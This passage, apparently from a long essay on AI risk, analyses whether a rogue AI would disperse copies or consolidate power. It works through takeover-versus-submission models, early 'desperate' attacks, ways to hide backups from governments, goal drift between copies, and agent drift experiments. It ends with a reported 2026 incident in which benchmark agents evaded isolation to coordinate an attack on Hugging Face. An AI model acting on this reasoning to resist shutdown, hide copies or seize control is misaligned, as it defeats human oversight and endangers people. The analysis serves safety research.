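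One government acting alone would have poor options against AI copies spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might try at short notice: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to strongly affect even a tenth of the Earth's land. Buildings might shield the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The internet is too redundant for a shutdown to be fully effective, and society depends on it. The hunting AI is speculative and might escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to coordinate before a crisis.

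States would have to agree on what they were facing before they could cooperate. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises about a massive cyberattack, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts took part. If China was responsible, participants favoured preparing for possible Chinese military action. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so participants put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly. Rivalry between two states might therefore protect a dispersed AI even if neither wanted to shelter it.

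The exercises are evidence of what experienced people think they would need in such a crisis, but not of how likely one is, because the scenario assumed that the agents had spread worldwide. Participants also expected the government to depend on companies, which own the affected systems and would have to supply information about them.

Each additional authority whose help is essential makes it less likely that every copy will be shut down. If five governments each have a 90% chance of acting in time, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten governments it is 35%. This favours the agent if one surviving copy is enough. A prior agreement can reduce that advantage by making the governments' decisions depend on one another. If a confirmed warning from one member triggers action by all, the authorities become a common-mode risk for the agent, and its copies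 become less independent even though they remain in the same places.

Such an agreement would have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once dangerous systems exist, restrictions on training matter less and governance has to focus on inference, or running trained models. Governments would need to know where the relevant chips were, have legal power over their operators, and share any reliable method of recognising the copies. The return of Emotet suggests that they would also have to keep searching for copies after the first operation.

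A more ambitious proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is to build chips that work only with a valid licence. Axios reports that the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism. If they did, whoever issued the licences could stop instances in many countries with one decision, unless the AI system could defeat the mechanism. The issuer would have no control over chips made without it or backups on ordinary disks, though a backup would need a processor to run on.

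## When concentrated power serves an agent better than dispersal

Premise 5 requires extra copies to do more for the agent's goal than anything else it could do with the same resources. The main rival to dispersal under this premise is consolidation, in which the agent gathers its resources or its decision-making under one centre. An AI system that controlled the chip licences itself, for example, would not need to hide copies from a licence issuer.

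### The case for consolidation

Large jobs often run faster on computers that are close together. Processors that share a calculation have to exchange results as they go, and distance delays every exchange. In optical fibre, a message takes about a tenth of a second to reach a computer 10,000 kilometres away and come back. Across 100 metres of a data centre, the round trip takes about a millionth of a second. A calculation that needs a million exchanges, one after another, would spend about a second waiting in the data centre and about 28 hours waiting between continents. Distance matters much less for jobs that need few exchanges. For example, an agent could run a thousand separate games of chess on computers around the world with almost no loss of speed.

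A single centre also makes joint decisions faster. If ten copies must agree before any of them acts, the slowest connection limits how quickly they can decide, and if one copy stops responding, the others must either wait or go ahead without it. This advantage disappears for local decisions. A copy near a forest fire can respond without asking anyone, while an order from a centre on Earth would take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars.

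The most important advantage of concentrated power is that a strong enough agent can remove a threat instead of hiding from it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes the extreme case, a "singleton", which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence or supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine if nothing else were able to endanger it or frustrate its plans. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers fails to solve. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

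Copies in rival states protect an agent from a government that wants to delete them. A singleton faces no such government, so it lacks one of the main reasons to disperse its copies, though earthquakes and its own mistakes could still harm it.

Concentrated power can also give an agent the resources for redundancy. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to gather resources almost without limit, whatever its final goals. It could use them for "backup systems or perimeter defenses", which he thinks could easily take more than one planet's worth of material. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to protect it. Once it could build spacecraft that copied themselves, gathering more would take it very little effort, so it might keep adding safeguards long after they had stopped making much difference.

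The redundancy argument's conclusion that an agent would favour many copies may apply best to a singleton, since extra copies would use very little of its resources. But a singleton would already have defeated the opponents who made the argument worrying, and it would make copies because it had material to spare.

In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how a dominant institution could stay in power. It would use reliably loyal AI systems for every task essential to its survival, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. Those systems could far outnumber everyone else, and in principle the institution could assign one to watch each person. It might also have to stay at the frontier of AI technology, perhaps by banning anything better, because a weaker system may not understand what a more capable one is doing. The main outside threat they think would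 remain is an alien civilisation that is already as powerful as the institution.

The report's argument is about how to keep power rather than how to gain it. It claims only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't treat dispersal as an alternative to dominance, since the institution it describes has both dominance and redundant stores.

Consolidation has its own risks. Bostrom warned in a 2005 paper that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, since "All the eggs are in one basket." Unlike a badly run state, a singleton has no neighbours to lose ground to or learn from. Bostrom's concern is civilisation, but an agent has a similar problem if its own central decision-maker can go wrong. He also mentions the burden of extra layers of bureaucracy, and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others can still fight back.

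### Dividing a fixed stock of resources

A small calculation shows when dispersal is worth what it costs. The example is hypothetical, and none of its numbers comes from a published source. An agent has *K* units of computing resources and divides them equally among *n* sites. Each site survives with probability *s*, independently of the others. The expected amount that survives is

*n* × *s* × (*K*/*n*) = *sK*.

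The number of sites cancels out, so with *K* = 12 and *s* = 0.9, the agent can expect to keep 10.8 units whether it uses one site or twelve. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as many are worth exactly twice as much to it, it gains nothing from dispersal. Any overhead for each site then makes a single site the better choice. If running a site uses up half a unit, for example, the agent keeps 10.35 units on average with one site and 9.45 with three.

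This doesn't contradict the arithmetic of independent copies, which gives the chance that *something* survives. Going from one site to three cuts the chance of losing everything from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of losing at least one site from 10% to 27%. Which of these matters more depends on how much the agent needs to have left. Here are its chances of keeping enough for three different jobs:

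| Units the job needs | One site | Three sites |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 90% | 97.2% |
| 12 | 90% | 72.9% |

Splitting twelve units evenly across three sites, rather than keeping them all at one, makes the job much more likely to succeed if any four units can finish it, but much less likely if it needs all twelve.

Many jobs fall between these cases, because a smaller site can still do something but does it less efficiently. Let a site's output be its resources raised to the power 1.2, so that doubling its size multiplies its output by about 2.3. If the surviving sites work separately, their expected total output is

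*s* × *K*¹·² / *n*⁰·².

The results for *K* = 12 and *s* = 0.9 are:

| Sites | Expected output | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 15.5 | 1% |
| 3 | 14.3 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 12.4 | 0.0001% |

An agent that wanted only the highest expected output this period would choose one site. It would accept a one-in-ten chance of ruin to get 25% more output than it could expect from three sites.

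The agent's choice can change if it has a longer future. Assume that any surviving site can rebuild the full twelve units, divided as before, by the start of the next period, and that the agent keeps whatever it has already produced. An agent with three sites has a lower expected total at first, catches up in the sixth period, and reaches 142 after ten periods, compared with 116 for an agent with one site. If the single site is destroyed early, its agent loses everything it would have produced later. Even an agent that values output linearly should therefore disperse its resources if it can rebuild them and has enough time.

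The advantage of dispersal depends on being able to regrow lost sites. If output is proportional to size and lost sites stay lost, the expected total over ten periods is about 70 for either one site or three. With regrowth, the expected total for three sites is about 108.

An AI forester that needs only one working site to restart its planting should disperse. An agent whose goal has diminishing returns should also disperse, because it would lose more by ending up with nothing than it would gain by doubling what it has. An agent with one huge calculation to finish by Friday should put everything in one place. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no reason in the short run to prefer three sites to one, and in the long run its choice depends on whether it can rebuild.

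The example overstates how much output the agent must give up to disperse, because it assumes that the agent must split its working resources. Storing a backup takes only disk space. If the agent keeps 11.9 units at one site and uses the remaining 0.1 for two backups elsewhere, its expected output falls only from 17.8 to 17.6. Provided each backup also has a 90% chance of surviving, the chance of losing everything is 0.1%, the same as with three working sites. Running a backup would still require computers, though, which an agent in hiding may struggle to find.

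### One centre in many places

A single working site with distant backups has its decisions in one place and its means of survival in several. Consolidating control doesn't require the agent to consolidate its hardware. The two can vary separately:

| | Computers in one place | Computers in many places |
|---|---|---|
| **One decision-maker** | One AI runs in one data centre. It acts quickly, but one fire can end it. | One AI directs distant sites or keeps backups there. A fire does limited damage, but a mistake at the centre can affect every site. |
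| **Many decision-makers** | Several independent AIs rent machines in one building. They may disagree, and one fire can still end them all. | Copies run in different countries and decide for themselves. They are hard to stop together and hard to coordinate. |

A singleton belongs in the top row but may be in either column, because Bostrom's definition concerns who makes the highest-level decisions and doesn't mention where the computers are. He describes an expanding singleton whose infrastructure is widely dispersed, in a sphere growing outwards from its home planet at some fraction of the speed of light.

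Bostrom also writes that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a good one might maintain a variety of societies so that a failure in one doesn't become a failure in all. It might have no central office, since common values, or a moral code that enough agents enforce on one another, could count as a single agency in his broad sense. An agent could therefore have much of the coordination of the top row while leaving many local decisions to its parts.

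The top-right arrangement avoids much, but not all, of the dilemma between power and dispersal. The agent can run its large calculations at one site, decide at one centre and still survive the loss of both. If the copies obey the centre, however, anyone who captures it may be able to stop them all with one order, a common-mode failure that distance doesn't prevent. But if the copies can ignore the centre, the agent no longer has a single decision-maker. The centre also needs a successor. If two backups each took over after losing contact, the agent would have two centres, and both might refuse to yield.

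An agent can manage these problems by keeping its sites in regular contact and agreeing on a successor in advance. This is harder when people are trying to stop it, because the messages that keep a dispersed system under one control also help investigators find it.

### Cooperation as a third option

An agent too weak to defeat its opponents may be able to make a deal with them instead of hiding. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might be able to threaten humanity but couldn't count on winning. He argues that Omohundro's drives are less dangerous in this case than in the case of very powerful AIs, because an AI that is less likely to win a conflict is also less inclined to start one. Its choice depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of winning and of losing.

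That comparison can be written as a threshold. Let *W* be the value to the agent of winning a conflict, *L* the value of losing one and *C* the value of cooperating. If the agent would win with probability *p*, it does better by fighting only if

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

With *W* = 100, *L* = 0 and *C* = 60, it needs a better than 60% chance of winning. Raising *C* to 90 raises the threshold to 90%. Shulman suggests two ways to reduce the danger if nobody can build robustly safe AI, and both raise the threshold. One is to build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. The other is to make a credible commitment that narrows the gap between what a potentially threatening system gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

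The value of a peaceful share depends on the agent's goal. Suppose cooperation gives the agent a tenth of all resources and losing a fight gives it nothing. An agent that values resources linearly should fight for the rest if it has more than a 10% chance of winning. If value rises with the square root of resources, a tenth is worth about 32% as much as the whole, so the agent should fight only if it has more than that chance of winning. If it has no use for more than a twentieth, it has nothing to gain by fighting. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes the same point about demands that can be satisfied, and adds that the losses from a conflict could easily exceed the extra gain from taking a grossly unequal share.

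Cooperation may also offer an AI much more than an equal share of resources. *Defect or Cooperate* describes a scenario in which ten AIs are loose on the internet and any of them might turn on the others. If their plans for the universe's matter are completely incompatible, each can expect about a tenth of it by sharing. But many goals would allow uses of matter that serve several of the AIs at once, so an AI that cooperates could also benefit from matter outside its own share.

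Goals with diminishing returns therefore favour both dispersal and cooperation, since an agent with such a goal would rather secure a modest amount than gamble for a large one. An agent that values resources linearly is the most tempted to seize everything and has the weakest reason to divide what it already holds. Bostrom's point about safeguards complicates this, because an agent with a modest goal could still want unlimited resources to make success more certain. He makes that claim about cases where the agent can acquire them without giving up anything it values, which would not be true of a war with humanity.

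Backups change the threshold too, and can make conflict more attractive. If a surviving backup makes defeat worth 30 instead of 0, the first agent in this example needs only a 43% chance of winning instead of 60%, because it has less to lose. A backup can also make cooperation more valuable by protecting the agent from partners who might break the deal and switch it off. The value of cooperation, *C*, would have to rise from 60 to 72 to bring the threshold back to 60%. Backups that the agent's partners know about could raise *C* that much, but secret ones might lower it, since finding one would give people a reason to end the deal.

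Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, presents a less hopeful model. An agent earns a reward *r* at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor *γ* per step. As long as it submits to human control, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step, so submitting is worth *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). If it takes control, nobody can shut it down afterwards, so taking control is worth *γr*/(1 − *γ*), minus a one-off penalty for the confrontation. With *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, submitting is worth about 50*r* and taking control about 99*r* before the penalty. The agent therefore does better by taking control unless the penalty exceeds about 49*r*.

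Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes the uncertainty that Shulman considers important. If a failed attempt left the agent with nothing, even an attempt with no other downside would need about a 51% chance of success. The model also gives the agent only two choices. If the agent could instead submit while keeping a backup that carried on after nine shutdowns in ten, and could replace the backup each time, the risk per step would fall from 1% to 0.1% and submitting would be worth 91*r*. Leaving aside any other downsides of the backup or the takeover, the backup would raise the agent's expected reward by about 84% as much as a certain takeover would. A takeover would then need a 92% chance of success to be worth trying, assuming that the agent also lost its backup if it failed.

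Dispersal does so well here because a takeover in Saklakov's model makes the agent safer but doesn't increase its reward per step, *r*. If control of the world doubled that reward, a takeover that was sure to succeed would be worth 198*r*, and the agent should attempt one whenever its chance of success was above 46%, even with the backup. A backup can replace power as a means of staying alive, but it doesn't give the agent more computers, land or money to pursue its goal.

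If fighting is so wasteful, both sides should prefer a settlement. Suppose a conflict would destroy a fifth of all resources and the AI would have a 30% chance of winning the rest. On average, fighting would leave the AI with 24% of the original total and humanity with 56%. If each side values resources linearly, any division that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both than fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls this problem the inefficiency puzzle of war, and argues that intelligent agents might still fail to avoid a conflict that is costly by their own standards. This can happen if either side doubts that the other will keep its word. That is why Shulman asks for a *credible* commitment, since an AI that expects to be switched off once it has handed over its work has little reason to accept a promised share.

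### Before the agent is strong enough

A singleton can keep as many backups as it likes, and a weak system that nobody has noticed may survive with a few. Concentration and dispersal conflict most in the transition between these two stages, when an agent is too weak to dominate but large enough to attract attention. The computing power that would bring the agent closer to dominance also makes it easier to find.

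Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition is weakest in this period. He says agents may not find resources worth the investment if they lack easy ways to gain them or compete with agents of similar power. He adds that when an agent can't rule out powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acting in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

Saklakov argues that if both sides are rational and know each other's incentives, no stable peace is possible once the AI loses nothing by confronting people. Either the AI attacks or people shut it down first. An AI that visibly gathers power before it can use that power would then invite the shutdown it was trying to prevent. In practice, people may not know the AI's incentives, which gives it a reason to conceal its strength but also makes it harder for a harmless AI to prove that it is safe.

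An AI may try to take over before it is sure of winning, as Sotala (2018) explains in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. If two AI systems could each take over the world given enough preparation, each has to worry that the other will move first. It may then act on slim odds because waiting would make them slimmer. For example, an AI might have a 30% chance of success today and a 90% chance after ten months of preparation. If its chance of being stopped is more than about 10% in each month of waiting, acting today gives the better odds.

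By Shulman's comparison, an AI in this race still shouldn't attack today if cooperation is worth more to it than a 30% chance of control, however many rivals it has. So Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", in which weak systems attack because they expect even worse odds later, require both competition and poor terms for cooperating. Rivals can make those terms worse, since an AI has little reason to value a promise from today's human authorities if it expects another AI to overthrow them.

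Sotala also notes that an AI which turns against its creators may not want to take over the world. It might only want enough autonomy to act for itself and to resist takeover by something stronger. Dispersal suits that aim much better than it suits conquest. Other AI systems may gain power without escaping or copying themselves. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google grows more and more powerful by following a strategic AI's advice, until society can no longer stop the company. The AI remains confined throughout but is effectively in control. People who profit from its advice protect it, and they could stop trusting it if they discovered a hidden copy.

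The longer an agent takes to gain power, the more it needs redundancy along the way. With a 1% risk of destruction each week, an agent at a single site has a 99% chance of surviving a one-week transition, so a second copy would hardly be worth making. Over five years, its chance of survival falls to about 7%. Keeping two independent copies, and replacing any lost one each week, would raise that to 97%. Someone who expects an AI to go from weakness to dominance in days can reasonably think that it would concentrate on power and leave backups for later, but anyone who expects the change to take years should think that it needs either copies or human partners long before it could rule anything.

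## What copies cost when their goals drift apart

An agent that relies on copies for years needs them to keep its goal for that long. Premise 5 requires the benefits of extra copies to outweigh their drawbacks. Besides using computing power and money and risking discovery, copies may undergo goal drift, a change in what a system pursues as a result of learning, acting or modification. Losing a copy leaves the AI forester with one fewer planter, but a copy that comes to value timber instead becomes a competitor with the same skills and perhaps the same passwords.

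### How identical copies come apart

Suppose two copies of the forester start with the same weights, memories and goal. After a year, the one working in a wet valley has learned to plant willows, and the one on a dry hillside has learned to plant pines. Both still want the forest restored, so their goals haven't drifted. Drift begins when learning changes what a copy wants. The hillside copy might spend so long preventing fires that it comes to value the absence of fire for its own sake, and starts clearing young trees because they burn.

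Deliberate modification can have the same effect. One copy might retrain itself to bargain better with landowners and end up caring more about closing deals than about planting.

A goal can also change because the concepts in it change. In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that most goals depend on other concepts the system has, and that it is unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts shift in meaning. One copy of the forester might study ecology and conclude that rows of a single species aren't a forest. Another might work from satellite images and count any land with enough tree cover as forest. Both would describe their goal in the same words, but the second would accept a plantation that the first would want to replace.

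Selection can spread a drifted goal even if drift is rare. Suppose loyal copies spend some of their resources on planting and increase their numbers by 10% per period, while drifted copies put everything into copying and increase by 20%. If 1% of the copies have drifted at the start, drifted copies will be the majority after about 53 periods, even if no other copy drifts. Shulman describes a similar pressure among brain emulations in a fiercely competitive market. If some changes to the software raised productivity but also raised the risk of insanity or changed values, competition could force almost everyone to adopt them.

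An agent can limit this kind of selection by fixing the number of copies, but it can't stop its opponents from selecting among them. If nine copies of the forester would obey a request to stop, but a tenth has drifted and would refuse, one request leaves only the tenth running.

### What error correction protects

Computers can preserve a stored goal almost perfectly. A simple method is to store every bit three times and go by the majority. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. Calculations can be protected in the same way, by having several machines perform each step and passing on the most common answer. According to Forethought's report, the hardware needed to keep errors at a fixed rate grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so even very long calculations remain practical. These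 methods assume that errors are independent, which is reasonable for random faults in a chip but not for a meteor strike, which would hit every part of the computer at once.

Goals can drift without any computing error. When the hillside copy learns from a year of fires, its computer may update every weight exactly as the learning rule prescribes. Error correction will then preserve the new weights, including any change to the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain that error correction guarantees correct storage and execution, but doesn't protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing information correctly.

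Engineers might avoid much of the problem by keeping the goal in a separate file that learning never alters. The agent could then store that file in many places and check it as often as needed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say this may be possible, but note that humans, the only example of general intelligence we have, seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. A separate file also wouldn't stop concepts from shifting, so the word "forest" could stay in the file for a million years while a copy's understanding of it changed.

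### Remedies that need contact

Forethought's report suggests several ways for a long-lived institution to prevent drift from spreading even if individual AI systems sometimes change their goals. Each of them works best when the systems can communicate:

| Remedy | How it limits drift | Contact it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | A copy returns to a tested earlier state before it has changed much. | Another copy enforces the reset and supplies the news the copy has missed. |
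| Supervision | A copy that has learned less approves the work of one that has learned more. | The supervisor sees the work regularly. |
| Testing | Testers put a copy through simulated situations, especially crises. | The testers need the copy's current state. |
| Central interpretation | One source decides what the goal requires in unclear cases. | Every copy can put questions to the centre. |
| Majority vote | Several copies judge the same question separately. | The copies exchange their answers. |

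Resets come closest to working without contact between copies, because a copy could restore itself from a saved file on a timer. But it would lose whatever it had learned since the file was made, and if its goals drifted before the timer ran out, it might cancel the reset. Another copy could prevent this by enforcing the reset, but anyone who captured that copy could then control both.

If one central source interprets the goal for every copy, the copies don't settle unclear cases in different ways, and a copy that is unsure can ask the source. But this has a similar weakness, because the source becomes a single point of failure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest having several sources that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

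Supervisors also need to tell drift from ordinary learning. They can give a less-informed version of the system a short, faithful account of what the better-informed version now wants. If the less-informed version is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the better-informed version has probably drifted. Another warning sign is a judgement that depends on the order in which the system heard the arguments. The forester could start three fresh copies and tell one about fires first, another about tree growth first and the third about both together. If they disagreed about clearing young trees, the order would be affecting the decision.

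Even an institution with plenty of computers can't simulate every situation when it tests a system, particularly situations that take decades to unfold. A system that recognised a situation its testers couldn't simulate could misbehave only in that situation. The testers' own goals may also drift when they study the information that changed the system.

An agent that hides its copies has to limit the messages between them, so the copies that are hardest for investigators to trace are also the hardest for the other copies to correct. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 3% chance of drifting in each period. If they never communicate, the chance that at least one has drifted after ten periods is about 60%. If the agent can reliably reset all three at the end of every period, the chance that at least one is drifted at any given time never exceeds about 9%, and no copy stays drifted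 for longer than a period.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Their main case is a dominant institution, which can supervise its systems openly. But they also argue that space colonies too far apart to communicate could stay true to the original values, and could settle any differences when they met by a procedure agreed in advance. If that is right, copies can be both independent and loyal. However, the argument assumes that the colonies' values are already stable, and a hidden agent would have to achieve that stability before it cut off contact with its copies.

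### What a drifted copy costs

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how drift affects the best number of copies. In one period, each copy has a 10% chance of being lost and a separate 3% chance of drifting. The chance that at least one drifts is 1 − 0.97ᴺ, which is about 26% with ten copies and 95% with a hundred. Losing every copy costs the agent 100. Dealing with drifted rivals costs it 5, however many there are. With *N* copies, its expected loss is

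100 × 0.1ᴺ + 5 × (1 − 0.97ᴺ).

| Copies | Expected loss from having no survivor | Expected loss from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 10.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 10 | close to 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 100 | close to 0 | 4.76 | 4.76 |

In this example, three copies are best, even though copies use no resources. A fourth copy would reduce the expected loss from having no survivor by 0.09 but increase the expected loss from drift by 0.14. Ten copies are about as good as two.

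A hundred copies are still better than one here, because the total loss from drift can never exceed 5. If each drifted copy adds its own loss of 5, three copies remain best, but 68 or more are worse than one. If a rival causes a loss of 50 instead of 5, perhaps because it knows where the other copies are and wants to delete them, the agent should stop at two.

The formula overstates how useful the copies are because it counts a drifted copy as a survivor. If we count only copies that survive and keep the goal, each has an 87.3% chance of being useful. The expected loss is then 0.64 with three copies and 0.60 with four, so the best number rises to four. Drift increases the drawbacks of each copy, but it also makes each copy less dependable, which is a reason to have one more.

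### Backups that fall out of date

Stored backups don't drift, so an agent with one instance and two backups has an expected loss of 0.25 by the first formula, less than half the figure for three instances. This assumes that backups survive as well as instances do and that something will start one when the agent needs it. Drift is therefore mainly a reason not to run many copies, and hardly counts against storing them.

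But a backup's knowledge goes out of date. If someone starts a twenty-year-old backup of the forester, it won't know where the trees are, which pests have arrived or who owns the land. It will have to learn all this at once, and learning is one of the causes of drift. Forethought's report raises the same difficulty about restarting an AI judge from its original state to settle a dispute. Restarting avoids exposing the judge to anything unnecessary, but if the world has changed a lot, the facts it needs for its decision might change its values too.

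The forester could save a new backup every year, but each one would also preserve any drift since the last. It would do better to keep every backup, which needs only disk space, so that a copy from the first year could review the goals of the copy from the twentieth. The running instance would still have to reach the storage site once a year, and it must not be able to alter the older files.

### Shared flaws or different goals

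Copies that learn the same things in the same way may all drift together, which is worse for the original goal than drifting apart. They won't become rivals, but none of them will pursue that goal. Suppose three copies have a 3% chance of drifting together, and that this is as bad for the agent as losing all of them. Its expected loss is then 3.1, almost five times the 0.64 it faces when they drift independently.

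An agent that settles questions by majority vote among its copies has a reason to vary them. If each of three copies has an independent 3% chance of misjudging a question, the majority will be wrong only about 0.26% of the time. If all their mistakes come from a shared flaw, the majority will be wrong 3% of the time, as often as a single copy. To make their mistakes more independent, the agent could give the copies different information, training or software.

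However, different information and training also cause copies to drift apart, and the more a copy differs from the agent, the more Omohundro's doubt about its commitment applies. Ideally, the agent would vary everything that leads to shared mistakes and keep the goal fixed. That would be straightforward if the goal were in a separate file, but if the same weights hold both the goal and the habits of reasoning, the agent may not know which differences would leave the goal unchanged.

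### Drift in experiments

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift in AI agents built on four language models. Each agent ran a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt (the model's standing instructions) gave it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressed the agent towards a competing goal such as profit, without directly instructing it to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that the agent put into companies that fit its assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

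Over 20 runs per setting, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agents to ignore everything except the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

A second test checked for early signs of a means becoming an end, as it had for the hillside copy. The agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Across the models, agents were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

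To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their record, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

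In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same simulated fund and found that newer models resist pressure much better. Apart from GPT-4o mini, every model they tested showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer run that included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

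These results matter for an agent that passes its memories to its copies, because a new instance that would have kept the goal by itself may adopt the drift in the record it inherits. Withholding the record would prevent this, but the new instance would then know no more than an old backup. Correcting a drifted copy by message may also fail. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt partway through a model's own run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but the version of Claude that reasons before it answers was good at switching.

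These experiments don't give us a realistic value for the 3% in the example. The goals came from prompts and lasted for tens of steps, whereas the redundancy argument is usually about goals that a system acquires in training and keeps for years. The scores also measure behaviour, which can go wrong for reasons other than goal drift. Several models identified the right goal but failed to sell the wrong shares, and a clearer prompt made GPT-5-mini consistent. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the difference between the two studies shows how quickly such results can change.

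### Do copies work together better than people?

Copies that keep the same goal may have a large advantage over people, who have to persuade, pay or threaten one another to cooperate. In his paper on brain emulations, Shulman predicts that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A superorganism could staff an entire army, civil service and police force with copies with the same motives. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

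Shulman illustrates the advantage with a hypothetical war between two powers. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for inhabitants who care about themselves, but for a superorganism that can quickly replace its members, it would be no worse than routine deletions and replacements.

The same ability could help keep the peace. Two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The states could regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so that neither had to fear the other would use what the inspectors learned in an attack.

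The economist Robin Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He observes that successful systems share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. Even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. Two foresters who want the same forest may both bring saplings while neither brings water.

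Hanson also doubts that shared values would be easy to maintain. When the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change separately, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Shulman's method of replacing each copy after a short time avoids this, but Hanson thinks it would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge into one mind, so the group would lose much of what they had learned. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. He grants that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

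Hanson's objections apply more to large joint projects than to copies that an agent keeps for protection. A few backups don't need to cooperate on anything complicated, unlike thousands of active instances, which would also have the most varied experiences. But contracts work only if someone enforces them. Hanson's emulations could rely on law for this, whereas an AI that hides its copies can't take a drifted one to court. It would have to rely on shared goals, so drift would be more dangerous for it than for an AI operating openly.

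Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Suppose four players each have 10 units, and the game doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. Each unit a player contributes earns the group 2 units but returns only half a unit to that player. Copies that all want to maximize the group's total should contribute everything, while copies that each want the most for themselves should contribute nothing, even though their code is identical. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a one-round game with groups of four to study how step-by-step reasoning affects GPT-4o's cooperation, and *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) uses a repeated game to study self-recognition. Such games are better for testing whether a model will give something up for others than whether copies with one goal can carry out a plan, because each player receives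 a separate payoff.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together on an attack that nobody had assigned to them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, which targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

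Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, who estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. The incident therefore mostly shows how instances of a single model behaved towards one another.

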